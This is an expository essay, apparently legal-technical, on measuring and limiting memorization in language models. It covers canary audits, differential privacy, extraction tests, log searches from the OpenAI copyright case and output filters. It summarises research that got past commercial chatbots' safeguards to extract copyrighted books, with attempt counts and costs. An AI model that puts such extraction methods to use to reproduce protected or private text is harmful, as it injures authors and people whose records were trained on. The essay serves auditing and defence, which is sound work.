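Early audits trained a model hundreds or thousands of times, each time including or leaving out a single canary, which is too expensive for a large language model. In 2023 Steinke and colleagues showed how to audit with a single training run. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (Boglioni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in detail. The tester writes a large set of canaries and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to insert it. After training, the tester guesses that the canaries with the highest scores were in the data and those with the lowest were not, and may abstain on the rest.

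If training has privacy loss $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ is negligible, each guess is right with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, which is 88% at $\varepsilon = 2$. Suppose the tester makes 100 guesses and gets 95 right. A tester limited to 88% would do that well less than 2% of the time, so the tester can conclude with reasonable confidence that $\varepsilon$ is above 2.

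A single run usually produces a lower estimate of privacy loss than many runs would, which makes training look more private than it is. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues attribute much of this gap to interference among canaries (*Detectability without Interference*, 2026). Inserting one canary changes the model's score for similar canaries, which makes it harder for the tester to tell which were in the data.

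Recent research has therefore concentrated on designing better canaries. Boglioni and colleagues optimized theirs, and in some settings got estimates more than twice as high as those from standard canaries. But Dagréou and colleagues point out that the optimization can take enough training to cancel out the computation saved by using one run. Their method chooses canaries that each strongly affect their own score and barely affect the others' scores, and it uses up to a hundred times less computation. Both groups tested their methods on image classifiers, so a company that trains language models cannot assume the same gains.

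Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, tested a language model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, which has 12 billion weights. They had it write emails to use as canaries at a high *temperature*, which makes a model choose less probable words more often. The results were odd but still recognizable as emails. They then fine-tuned the same model on the Enron emails with 3,000 of these canaries mixed in and kept another 3,000 for comparison. Moderately odd canaries were the easiest to extract, and very odd ones were the easiest to detect. Both generally revealed more than canaries made of random tokens or of invented personal details in a fixed template.

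A weak set of canaries gives a reassuring result with no extra effort, so a hospital that reports a clean audit should say what kind of canaries it used. Mitchell and colleagues' canaries suit a hospital well because writing them requires only the format of the private records, so staff can read and repeat them without exposing a patient.

The same study tested a popular workaround, which is to fine-tune a model on private records and release only new text that the model writes. The researchers fine-tuned a second model on 100,000 emails written by the first, then detected many of the original canaries in it and reconstructed some. Releasing the emails leaked much less than releasing the first model would have, but a hospital couldn't call invented notes safe merely because a model wrote them.

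### How many copies it takes

A canary test becomes more useful when the tester varies the number of copies. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) put each of 800 email addresses and phone numbers into fine-tuning data 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. They fine-tuned four models with one to two billion weights, then gave each model the text that came before each value. They counted an extraction if the value appeared anywhere in the answer.

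After ordinary fine-tuning, Gemma 2 2B reproduced 47% of the canary values that had appeared five times in the training data and 88% of those that had appeared ten times. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 16% and 64% at the same frequencies. Gemma 3 1B reproduced almost none at ten copies and 62% at fifty. The researchers also fine-tuned Gemma 2 on the same 50 canaries at increasing frequencies. It reproduced none of them when they appeared once and 98% when they appeared 50 times, so the increase did not come from differences between the groups of canaries.

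A hospital can use a curve like this to set its own rules. If its model starts to reproduce values at five copies, the hospital needs to keep repeated patient details below five copies. It would not have learned this from another model's results. When courts compare costs and risks, the curve also helps them estimate the chance that a particular kind of record will come out, which is the hardest quantity to estimate.

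The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with clipped gradients but no noise. In Llama, clipping cut the extraction rate at ten copies from 64% to almost zero, but at fifty copies the model reproduced every value. In Gemma 3, clipping raised the rate at fifty copies from 62% to 83%. A developer that clips gradients without adding noise therefore cannot count on getting part of DP-SGD's protection.

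With both clipping and noise at $\varepsilon = 5$, the researchers extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts across four models with three training runs each. They also extracted nothing when they sampled ten answers for each value, or when they used $\varepsilon = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 8$.

In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (June 2026), Marek, Rossi and colleagues concluded that $\varepsilon = 8$ leaves private data vulnerable and that developers should aim for less than 0.1. They fine-tuned small open models in four ways, then tried to identify which texts had been in the fine-tuning data. At $\varepsilon = 8$, their strongest attack averaged 0.73 on text unlike the model's original training data and 0.78 on text that resembled it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Text that resembled the original data was just as vulnerable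 whether or not the model had already trained on that text.

Noor and colleagues tried to recover a value, while Marek and colleagues' headline results concern only whether a text was in the data, a fact that $\varepsilon = 8$ barely protects even in theory. Marek and colleagues' strongest attacker was also unusually well equipped, having trained a similar model on other records from the same source. When the attacker had only the public model that the developer started from, the average scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.55. On present evidence, $\varepsilon = 5$ or 8 looks adequate for a hospital worried that strangers will read a diagnosis, but not for one that must conceal who its patients are, perhaps from a former employee with access to similar notes.

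Marek and colleagues also found that protection at the same $\varepsilon$ depended on how the developer fine-tuned the model. On text unlike the original training data, the strongest attacker's average score was 0.87 when the developer retrained only the model's last layer and 0.64 when the developer used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. An auditor who sees only the advertised $\varepsilon$ would miss this difference.

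### What differential privacy costs

The most ambitious public test of the method is VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights that Google released in September 2025 and trained with differential privacy from the start. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), its privacy guarantee is $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. To reach this, Google used batches of about 518,000 examples on 2,048 specialized chips. The large batches spread the noise over many examples, so each weight adjustment is less random.

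The researchers ran the 50-token test on about a million samples of the model's training data and found no memorization, even when they counted outputs that differed slightly from the original text. Earlier and later Gemma models that Google trained without differential privacy all showed some memorization, although the amount fell from one generation to the next as Google changed its methods.

VaultGemma's percentage scores on three standard tests show the cost.

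| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |

*VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of the model, compares its usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, which is a newer design. But the largest loss is in general knowledge, as one would expect from differential privacy. A fact that appears in only one training sequence has almost no effect on the model, whether it is somebody's phone number or the capital of a small province.

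Sinha and McKenna's other main finding is that a developer with a fixed computing budget should train a much smaller model, with much larger batches, than it would without differential privacy. Both the noise and the smaller size would weaken the model, which is a problem for a company that wants the strongest one possible. No published result shows that anyone can train a leading general model this way and keep it competitive, so a court would have little basis for requiring it.

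Fine-tuning is a more realistic case. According to *JAX-Privacy*, Google has fine-tuned models with several billion weights under differential privacy on thousands of machines. In a conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented the method as ready for companies to use on their own data. A hospital can also download the software for free.

The hospital would still lose some accuracy. Noor and colleagues fine-tuned models with and without differential privacy and measured how well they performed two tasks. One was sorting news stories into four topics, and the other was judging whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing is right about 33% of the time.

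| Model | News topics, ordinary | News topics, $\varepsilon = 5$ | Sentence logic, ordinary | Sentence logic, $\varepsilon = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

These losses are large, but the experiment probably overstates them. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used the same settings for every kind of training, including batches of only 64 examples. Small batches work especially badly with differential privacy. A developer that tuned its settings for private training should see smaller losses, though it would have to run the training to learn how much smaller.

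Private training can also make a model state more falsehoods. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some on recent AI products that the original model could not have known about. They asked it to write those articles and used software to check each claim. After ordinary fine-tuning, 37.7% of the claims about AI topics were correct. At $\varepsilon = 16$ the figure was 33.8%, and at $\varepsilon = 8$ it was 31.6%, slightly below the 32.9% that the model scored before fine-tuning. On science topics the drop was smaller, from 56.1% to about 53.5%.

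The private models wrote false statements in place of facts they had failed to learn, rather than just leaving those facts out. The noise spreads a model's probability for each next word over more alternatives, including false ones. Five graduate students who checked a sample of the claims by hand also found more unsupported statements from the private model.

Developers often judge how much private training degrades a model by *perplexity*, a measure of how well the model predicts text, and the private models in this study often scored better on it than the ordinary one. A hospital or a patient's lawyer who relied on perplexity alone would underestimate the burden of differential privacy, because the measure misses some of the harm that private training can cause. To argue that private training is too burdensome, a hospital should count the wrong statements about medicines and allergies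 that a privately trained model makes on the hospital's own tasks.

### Which record the guarantee protects

Differential privacy is defined in terms of one record, and the developer decides what counts as a record. For VaultGemma it is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google splits long documents into several sequences and can repeat a document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each repeated sequence as a separate record. By a standard result, the limit for a group of records grows in proportion to the group's size. A phone number in seven sequences therefore has an $\varepsilon$ of up to 14, which allows its probability to rise by a factor of more than a million. Sinha and McKenna say that the model can usually supply a fact that many sequences contain.

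The fine-tuning results need the same correction. In Noor and colleagues' study, each copy of a phone number counted as a separate example, so at fifty copies the formal limit is $\varepsilon = 250$, which is too weak to offer any practical protection. The researchers' failure to extract anything is still good evidence, but it rests on the attacks they tried, not on the formal limit.

For the hospital, the natural record is everything it holds about one patient. A patient with 40 notes gets very little protection from a guarantee that covers one note at a time. Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting each user instead of each sequence wherever the developer can tell whose data is whose, and a hospital nearly always can. Protecting each patient usually requires more noise, or a limit on how many notes each patient contributes. Removing repeated text first also helps, because it leaves fewer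 copies for the guarantee to cover.

A guarantee also covers only the stage of training in which the developer applied it. If the hospital fine-tunes privately on top of an ordinary public model, this protects its patients but not people whose details the public model had already memorized. The VaultGemma team warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security. Marek and colleagues found that most kinds of private fine-tuning had almost no effect on passages memorized during the original training. Private initial training also does not protect data used in later, ordinary fine-tuning. VaultGemma was initially trained privately, but when Noor and colleagues fine-tuned it in the ordinary way, it reproduced 46% of the values that had appeared 50 times.

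### What a clean canary test leaves open

If a developer's canaries all have an exposure near 1, its training settings do not make the model memorize that kind of canary at those numbers of copies. Real records may be more common in the data than the developer believes, or easier to memorize than random digits. Noor and colleagues tested how well exposure predicted which values they would manage to extract, and it scored 0.69, again on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. This is far less reliable than the sharp threshold that Carlini and colleagues found in *The Secret Sharer*, probably in part because the newer study ranked canaries against only 1,000 others. That limits exposure to about 10 bits, so it cannot separate a well-memorized value from a perfectly memorized one.

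Exposure is therefore better for comparing training methods than for showing that individual records are safe. Mitchell and colleagues call a good audit result "a necessary but often insufficient condition" for considering a model private, and also recommend DP-SGD for sensitive data. A failed test is much more informative. If the hospital released a model that had reproduced its canaries in testing, it could hardly argue that a leak of real notes was unforeseeable.

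Canaries have to be in the data before training starts. Carlini and colleagues proposed training a separate test model with identical settings, which doubles the cost of training. Mitchell and colleagues prefer to put the canaries into the final training run, so that the audit examines the model people will use. In their main experiment, ten copies of each canary replaced 6.4% of the emails. They chose this high share to get clear statistics, and they expect a company to use fewer canaries to protect its model's quality. *Unmasking the Secret Code* compares each model with one fine-tuned without canaries to measure how much the canaries reduce quality.

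A hospital fine-tuning a model on its notes can plant canaries with very little extra work if it plans to do so from the start. Adding them after a complaint would test a new model, not the one that leaked. A developer that planted none can still search the model's output for real training data.

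## Extraction tests and searches of real conversations

After training, a developer can run an extraction test by trying to make the model reproduce its training data. After release, the developer can also search its logs of ordinary conversations for training text that the model has given to users.

These measurements are useful for different legal questions. An extraction test shows what the model has memorized and what a determined person could obtain. It helps a negligence court decide whether a leak was foreseeable, and a copyright court decide whether the model contains a copy. A log search shows how often text leaks in normal use, which is the closest thing to a measurement of the probability in the Hand formula. It can also show that a particular stranger received a particular text, which the woman with the phone number would need to prove. An extraction test is still needed when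 a log search finds no leaks, because a hospital's chatbot that has never repeated a patient's note may still do so for the first person who tries to get one.

### Books recovered from commercial chatbots

The methods that extracted text from GPT-2 worked poorly on chatbots, which developers train further to hold a conversation and refuse some requests. But Rijo recounts that in November 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got ChatGPT to output training data at 150 times its normal rate. Rijo also mentions a study, cited in a draft Council of Europe report, in which extracting email signatures cost around $200.

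Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They gave each system the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and counted only long passages that matched the book nearly word for word. These are their best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| System | Share of the book recovered | Attempts needed to get past safeguards |
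|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | None |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | None |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 5,179 |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, and only part of that chapter matched the book. According to Rijo, the longest unbroken passage from any system was 9,070 words, and recovering the text cost $2.44 with Gemini, $8.16 with Grok and $55 to $135 per book with Claude. Few people would pay $55 to pirate a paperback, which weakens any claim that extraction from Claude replaces sales. But Google could hardly argue that only a well-funded attacker would attempt an extraction that costs $2.44.

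The headline percentages overstate what a typical book would yield. The researchers mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized heavily, but most of their experiments on eleven books still in copyright recovered 10% or less, though Claude produced nearly all of two of them. The researchers used different settings for each system, picking those that recovered the most text, and do not claim to have found the maximum for any of them, so the table does not show which companies took more care. The results describe models that were on sale in 2025, and developers may have done better or worse since.

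Such evidence is valuable to authors because earlier plaintiffs lacked it. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* both noted the lack of compelling evidence that the models could reproduce the plaintiffs' books. An author who brings a similar case can now show the court a method that worked on commercial products, but she would still have to show that it works on her own book.

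### What a 0.1% chance amounts to

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a memorized passage once and never again. A test that asks only once will usually miss such a passage. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, set out a better measure, which they credit to Hayes and colleagues. If a passage has probability $p$ of appearing in one answer, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ independent answers is

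$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p$ at 0.1%, this gives the 63% chance in a thousand queries mentioned earlier. A 95% chance takes about 3,000 queries, or about 30,000 if $p$ is 0.01%. Because the measure expresses a leak as the number of queries needed, a court can ask whether someone would plausibly send 3,000 queries for this information, which is easier to judge than whether the model "can" reproduce it. A journalist looking for a politician's diagnosis might send that many, but someone who mistyped the name of a pharmacy would not.

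If ten million users of a popular product each send one prompt that has a 0.1% chance of producing the passage, about 10,000 of them will receive it without trying to extract it.

An outsider can estimate $p$ only by paying to query the model. A developer can usually calculate it directly by running the passage through the model once and multiplying the token probabilities. With sensible prompts, the hospital could therefore check every note in its records for far less than an attacker would spend on one patient.

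The settings used in a test also affect its result. Luo and colleagues studied diffusion language models, which start with blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The same model reproduced more training text verbatim when it filled in the blanks in smaller steps. A test therefore has to use the settings that users will get.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

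The largest public search of real conversations comes from the copyright litigation that the *New York Times*, other news publishers and a group of book authors brought against OpenAI in New York. In September 2026, the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule on fair use without a trial. He had not ruled by mid-November (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

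OpenAI had to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI reports in its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that its expert searched them for the publishers' articles and found 24 cases of verbatim reproduction. In its brief against the authors, OpenAI (2026) gives the results of similar searches for their books.

| Who searched | Text they searched for | Conversations | Cases found | Cases per million |
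|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | The publishers' articles | 20 million | 24 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI's expert | 212 books | 20 million | 14 | 0.7 |
| The authors' side | The authors' books | 108 million | 31 | 0.3 |

Most of the matches were short. Of the 14 passages from books, 12 were 32 words or shorter, and the longest was 122 words. The longest passages that OpenAI mentions from the news articles were 29 and 43 words long.

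According to OpenAI, the publishers' own experts also found very low rates: 0.00011% for the *Times* and the Daily News group, 0.00002% for Ziff Davis, 0.000008% for the Center for Investigative Reporting and 0.000002% for The Intercept. These percentages are hard to compare. The last one would be less than half a conversation in a sample of 20 million, so the experts can't all have divided by the same total. A small outlet also has fewer articles to match, which lowers its rate whatever the model has memorized.

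These figures come from OpenAI because much of the other side's evidence is secret. The section on models reproducing books to users is almost entirely blacked out in the public version of the Authors Guild (2026) brief.

### Why a tiny rate can mean thousands of leaks

The court cut the sample down to 20 million conversations from tens of billions of logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). At 24 cases in 20 million, every ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 cases, with a range of roughly 8,000 to 18,000 to allow for chance variation in the count of 24.

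The harm from 12,000 cases depends on what leaked. If each case is 30 words from an old news article, the *Times* is unlikely to lose many subscribers, and OpenAI's argument that this does not harm the market is fairly strong. If each case were a patient's diagnosis, every one would be a complete injury on its own. At $500 each, the figure from the invented hospital example, the 12,000 cases would do $6 million of harm. A court applying the Hand formula therefore has to multiply the rate by the number of conversations and the harm per leak before it can call the rate negligible.

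The count also depends on what the searchers look for. In an earlier filing, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with their claims about ChatGPT's output. That leaves up to 2,000 conversations that might, compared with 24 cases of verbatim copying. The publishers also complain of close summaries and of text that ChatGPT fetched from the web, neither of which is strictly memorized text. Searchers can also mistake text that a user pasted into the chat for memorized text unless they read the conversation around each match.

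### What the search could not find

The search covered only the publishers' articles and 212 books. The 24 cases therefore don't show whether song lyrics, computer code, other people's novels or home addresses leak more or less often.

To protect ChatGPT's users, OpenAI ran software to remove identifying information from the conversations before handing them over. The first version contained more than 19 billion redactions, according to the publishers' motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI later supplied a version with fewer. If ChatGPT had given a user a stranger's phone number, the software would probably have deleted it along with the user's own. The best-known log search is therefore almost useless for estimating how often a chatbot leaks private information. To measure this, a company would have to search its logs before removing personal details, with tight controls on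 who sees the results.

The publishers also allege that the sample is unrepresentative. According to News Plaintiffs, OpenAI deleted or replaced about 10% of the selected conversations, and the sample contains nothing from businesses' ChatGPT accounts or from OpenAI's API, which connects other companies' software to its models. The court had not decided the sanctions motion when the parties filed their briefs in September 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

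The replaced 10% matters less than it sounds. If those conversations had contained copied articles ten times as often as the others, the count would have been about 46 instead of 24. The missing products could matter more, because software developers can use a model in ways that the ChatGPT app doesn't allow. Timing could matter too. In March 2026 the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company introduced a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

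Even a perfect sample would measure the whole product, including its filter and its training to refuse certain requests. A low rate could mean that the model has memorized very little, or that good safeguards prevent a model that has memorized a great deal from revealing it. The difference may not matter for a negligence claim over a chatbot, since users interact only with the whole product. It matters a great deal if the developer later publishes the weights, because the product's safeguards do not go with them.

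### The experts' attempts to force copying

Both sides in New York also ran extraction tests. OpenAI's expert sent prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and other works, and none of the more than 68,000 answers reproduced their text. He then used more aggressive prompts on 19 works, sending over 9,400 in all, and recovered an average of 2.3% of each work's content.

The zero is good evidence that ordinary questions rarely lead ChatGPT to reproduce an old article. It is weaker evidence about individual articles, because 68,000 answers are only about 96 per work. If seven of the 710 works each had a 0.1% chance of appearing in each of their 96 answers, the expert would still have had about an even chance of seeing none of them.

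The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, along with unreleased models and settings that ordinary ChatGPT users don't have. According to OpenAI, they got partial copies of less than 2.6% of the works, and those copies contained on average less than 4.4% of each work's text. OpenAI compares this to the Google Books case, which Google won even though the plaintiffs' experts had pieced together 16% of a book from search results.

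That comparison supports OpenAI's position that the model doesn't replace the newspaper, but it doesn't show that the model has memorized little. The *Times* alone is suing over about 6 million articles, and 2.6% of those would be about 157,000. The test is closer to an attack than to normal use, so it is suited to measuring what the model has memorized, and OpenAI is right that it is weak evidence of what readers receive.

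The authors' expert sent more than 5.3 million prompts, nearly all of which contained passages from the books and instructions to continue them. The longest unbroken result was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, which is 0.62% of the novel, according to OpenAI. That is far too little to replace reading the novel, but it is clear proof of memorization, because no model writes 1,899 consecutive words of a particular novel by coincidence. The result doesn't conflict with that of Ahmed and colleagues, who extracted part of the first chapter of *Harry Potter* from GPT-4.1, because GPT-4.1 is not one of the models in the lawsuit.

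### Five words or thirty-seven

All these counts depend on how long a match has to be. The 2026 paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* shows how much difference this makes. It fine-tuned three large models on novels by one author, then tested how much of other copyrighted books the models would write. It reported that a fine-tuned model could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper argues that the method behind this figure is invalid. Cooper co-wrote the January 2026 study of commercial systems, so is not a neutral party, but the objections are specific enough to check.

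The researchers cut each book into excerpts of a few hundred words and had GPT-4o summarize each in about half as many words. They gave each summary to the fine-tuned model and asked it 100 times to write the passage in the author's style. Any run of five or more consecutive words that also appeared anywhere in the book counted as recovered. Their score was the share of the book's words that at least one such run covered.

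A five-word match is far shorter than the usual minimum of 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper's example of a match is "two cups on the table", which a writer might produce without having read the book. A book with 300 excerpts yields 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book contains. Repeated sampling makes coincidental matches more likely, just as it makes extraction more likely. A stock phrase with a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in each output would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 30,000 outputs. The score would then count every place in the book where the phrase occurs.

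The summaries create another problem, because they often contain exact phrases from the book. The researchers tried to correct for this by removing any run of five words that also appeared in the prompt. But a model that copied four words from the summary and guessed the next one would still score a match.

The researchers could have tested how much these problems matter by running the same procedure on books published after the models' training ended, which the models cannot have memorized. A 60% score on those books would mean that most of an 85% result was coincidence and leaked phrasing, while a 5% score would mean that the result stood despite the short matches. According to Cooper, the paper contains no such control, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth. It also omits the cost of the experiments, which a court would need to know to judge whether anyone would use this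 procedure to avoid buying a book.

Cooper accepts that the paper found genuine extraction in some books, where the longest matches ran to hundreds of consecutive words. Cooper also thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal a great deal of undiscovered memorized text. The dispute is about how much of a book can be extracted, which matters to lawyers because it affects whether the copy could replace the original. Cooper went public partly because current and prospective plaintiffs had been asking about using the paper as evidence.

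The minimum match length also affects the New York figures. If it were five words, a search of 20 million conversations for phrases from millions of news articles would find an enormous number of matches, nearly all meaningless. A 37-word minimum would exclude a 29-word passage even if the model had certainly memorized it. Shorter matches can be reliable when another test supports them. According to PPC Land, to show that an article was in OpenAI's training data, the *Times* and the Daily News group require both a shared run of 16 words and that 80% of the article's three-word sequences appear in OpenAI's copy.

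Tests for leaked private information should measure how unlikely the text would be if the model had never trained on it, rather than count words. A phone number is a single short string, yet a model has almost no chance of guessing its ten digits. A diagnosis may be one common word that a model could easily guess. A length of 37 words is only a convenient substitute for this measure when the text is ordinary prose.

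### What a sound test needs

A test result means little without its budget, which is the number of queries, their cost and the settings the tester used. Ahmed and colleagues made up to 10,000 attempts to get past each system's safeguards, and succeeded with GPT-4.1 on attempt 5,179. A tester who had stopped at 5,000 would have reported that its safeguards held. The budget should therefore match the effort the developer ought to foresee from users. For a public chatbot trained on patients' notes, that includes someone willing to spend a few hundred dollars on one patient. A hospital that asks each question only once has tested for accidental leaks and should say so.

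The test also needs text that the model has never seen. The hospital could hold back a few hundred notes from training and run the same prompts on them. If the model gets 3% of the details in the held-back notes right, it is guessing those, and only a higher rate for the notes it was trained on points to memorization. Testing on the held-back notes would also reveal prompts that give away the answer. In a log search, the equivalent check is to read each match in context, to rule out text that the user supplied or the system had just fetched.

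The tester should choose the threshold before seeing the results, since a developer would otherwise be tempted to raise it to report fewer leaks, and a plaintiff's expert to lower it to report more. A developer could use 50 tokens for novels and news articles, but for patient records it should count any identifying detail that the model could not plausibly have guessed. Reporting results at several thresholds takes almost no extra work and would settle many arguments between experts in advance.

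Someone also has to act on what the test finds. On September 9, 2025, Ahmed and colleagues told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI about their results, then waited 90 days before publishing, a common practice in security research that gives companies time to fix problems. All the companies except xAI acknowledged the message. By November 29, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its Claude app, though the researchers do not attribute this to their warning. When the 90 days ended, their method still worked on some of the systems.

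After that September, none of the four companies could claim that such copying was unforeseeable. That alone would not make them negligent, because a fix might cost more than the harm it prevented, and one more copy of *Harry Potter* does little harm. But a company that received the warning and never considered whether a fix was worth the cost would have a poor defense.

The hospital would face a stricter standard, since a successful test on its model would identify a real patient. It would have to block the note, retrain the model without it or take the chatbot offline in far less than 90 days, because until then anyone who asked could get the note. It would also have to retest after every change to the model, because further fine-tuning can bring back text that an earlier version refused to produce.

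## Output filters and other measures after training

A hospital that finds a patient's diagnosis in its chatbot's answers needs a faster remedy than retraining. The usual remedy is an *output filter*, software that checks each response and blocks or changes text that matches protected material. A filter doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer can add one at any time, even to a model that somebody else trained.

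### How a filter works

An output filter compares the model's output with an index of the text to protect, such as song lyrics or patients' notes. It looks for identical text that is at least as long as a set match length. When it finds a match, it withholds the answer, cuts it short or makes the model write something else.

A filter can compare a model's output with an index of its training data after the model finishes an answer or while it is still writing. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes two problems with waiting until the answer is finished. A model that is very likely to produce a memorized passage may produce it again on every retry, leaving the user with no answer. A check that searches the index for the whole answer also misses one that starts with copied text and then diverges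 from it.

Their own method checks every token as the model writes. If the proposed token and the nine before it appear as a sequence in the index, the software sets the proposed token's probability to zero, and the model picks another.

Searching hundreds of gigabytes of training text at every step would be far too slow, so the researchers used a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a run of text, the software applies several hash functions, each of which picks one position in the row, and changes those bits to 1. To look up a run, it checks the same positions. If any bit is still 0, the run is definitely not in the index. If all are 1, the run is probably there, but other entries may have set those bits. A Bloom filter therefore never overlooks an entry, but it sometimes flags text that isn't in the index. For $N$ entries and a false alarm rate of $f$, the number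 of bits it needs is

$$m = \frac{-N \ln f}{(\ln 2)^2}$$

At a false alarm rate of 1%, the filter needs about 9.6 bits per entry, however long the entries are. The researchers' filter for an 800-gigabyte dataset took up 1.6 gigabytes, and 10,000 lookups took about 50 milliseconds on one processor core.

The filter cut the number of test passages that a model with six billion weights reproduced word for word from more than 12,000 to four. Those four got through because the researchers had indexed only runs that occurred at least ten times in the training data. That choice saves memory, but it would leave out, for example, a phone number that appeared on only one web page. Indexing every run would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. That is a small expense for a company, and indexing every run is the right choice for private records.

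### GitHub Copilot's filter for public code

The best-documented filter in commercial use is Copilot's. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the company introduced it in June 2022 as an option to block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code. *Establishing trust in using GitHub Copilot*, a guide by GitHub vice president Salva, gives the threshold as 65 lexemes, which are units of code such as names and symbols. The filter ignores spaces and tabs when it compares each suggestion with an index of the public code on GitHub. If it finds a match, it discards the suggestion and moves on to the next one (Salva, *How GitHub Copilot handles data*).

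Copilot customers decide whether to block matches. If they allow matches, Copilot can show links to the matching files and the name of any license, so programmers can give credit or remove the code. GitHub argued in 2022 that blocking does not suit every use. A programmer may be entitled to use open-source code as long as she follows its license.

About 1% of Copilot's suggestions match public code, but matches are more common when Copilot has little context, such as in a new, empty file. The average therefore understates the risk for someone starting a project. The index used for matching omits private repositories and code published outside GitHub, and GitHub refreshes it only every few months. Other developers can use the same matching service through Microsoft, but that version's index stops at April 6, 2023, according to Microsoft's *Protected material*.

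Copilot cuts off any response containing an email address, an IP address or a password written into code, whether or not the detail came from the training data.

GitHub promises to defend business customers against copyright claims over unmodified suggestions if they have set the filter to block. Under Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, a customer can instead follow the licenses that Copilot cites. Customers who build their own writing tools on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service must turn on a filter for protected text, test their product for copying and keep the test report. Microsoft doesn't cover text that the filter flags only after the user has received it. A hospital should also avoid delayed checks, because a stranger could read a patient's diagnosis before the filter blocks it.

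### Choosing the match length

A filter with a short match length blocks innocent phrases, and one with a long match length lets copied passages through. In the invented example below, a chatbot writes a million answers a month, and 200 of them contain text copied from the index. Each wrongly blocked answer costs five cents in lost usefulness.

| Match length | Harmless answers blocked | Copied passages missed | Monthly cost if a miss does $10 of harm | Monthly cost if a miss does $500 of harm |
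|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 30,000 | 4 | $1,540 | $3,500 |
| 11 words | 600 | 20 | $230 | $10,030 |
| 37 words | 5 | 120 | $1,200 | $60,000 |

If a miss costs $10, which might be reasonable for a verse of a song, 11 words is the best of the three. If a miss costs $500, as for a patient's diagnosis, five words is best. Going from 11 words to five adds $1,470 in wrongly blocked answers and prevents 16 misses, so it is worthwhile if a miss costs more than about $92.

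Microsoft's filter sets different limits for different types of text, allowing up to 11 words of a song's lyrics but up to 200 characters (roughly 35 words) of a news article. The stricter limit for lyrics makes sense because a dozen words can be a song's whole refrain.

To measure the drawbacks of a short match length, Ippolito and colleagues counted how many model answers from standard tests their ten-token filter would have altered. It would have altered 89% of summaries of bills in the US Congress, partly because the official names of laws run to more than ten tokens. Many of these hits were false alarms from the Bloom filter. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a 200-token summary has about an 85% chance of triggering at least one. Lowering the rate to 0.1% would cut that chance to about 17% and require only 50% more memory.

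The filter did worst on Russian text, where it would have altered nearly every answer. The model's token vocabulary was built around English, so ten tokens of Russian may be only two or three words. A developer that tests its filter only in English could miss this.

### Where filters fail

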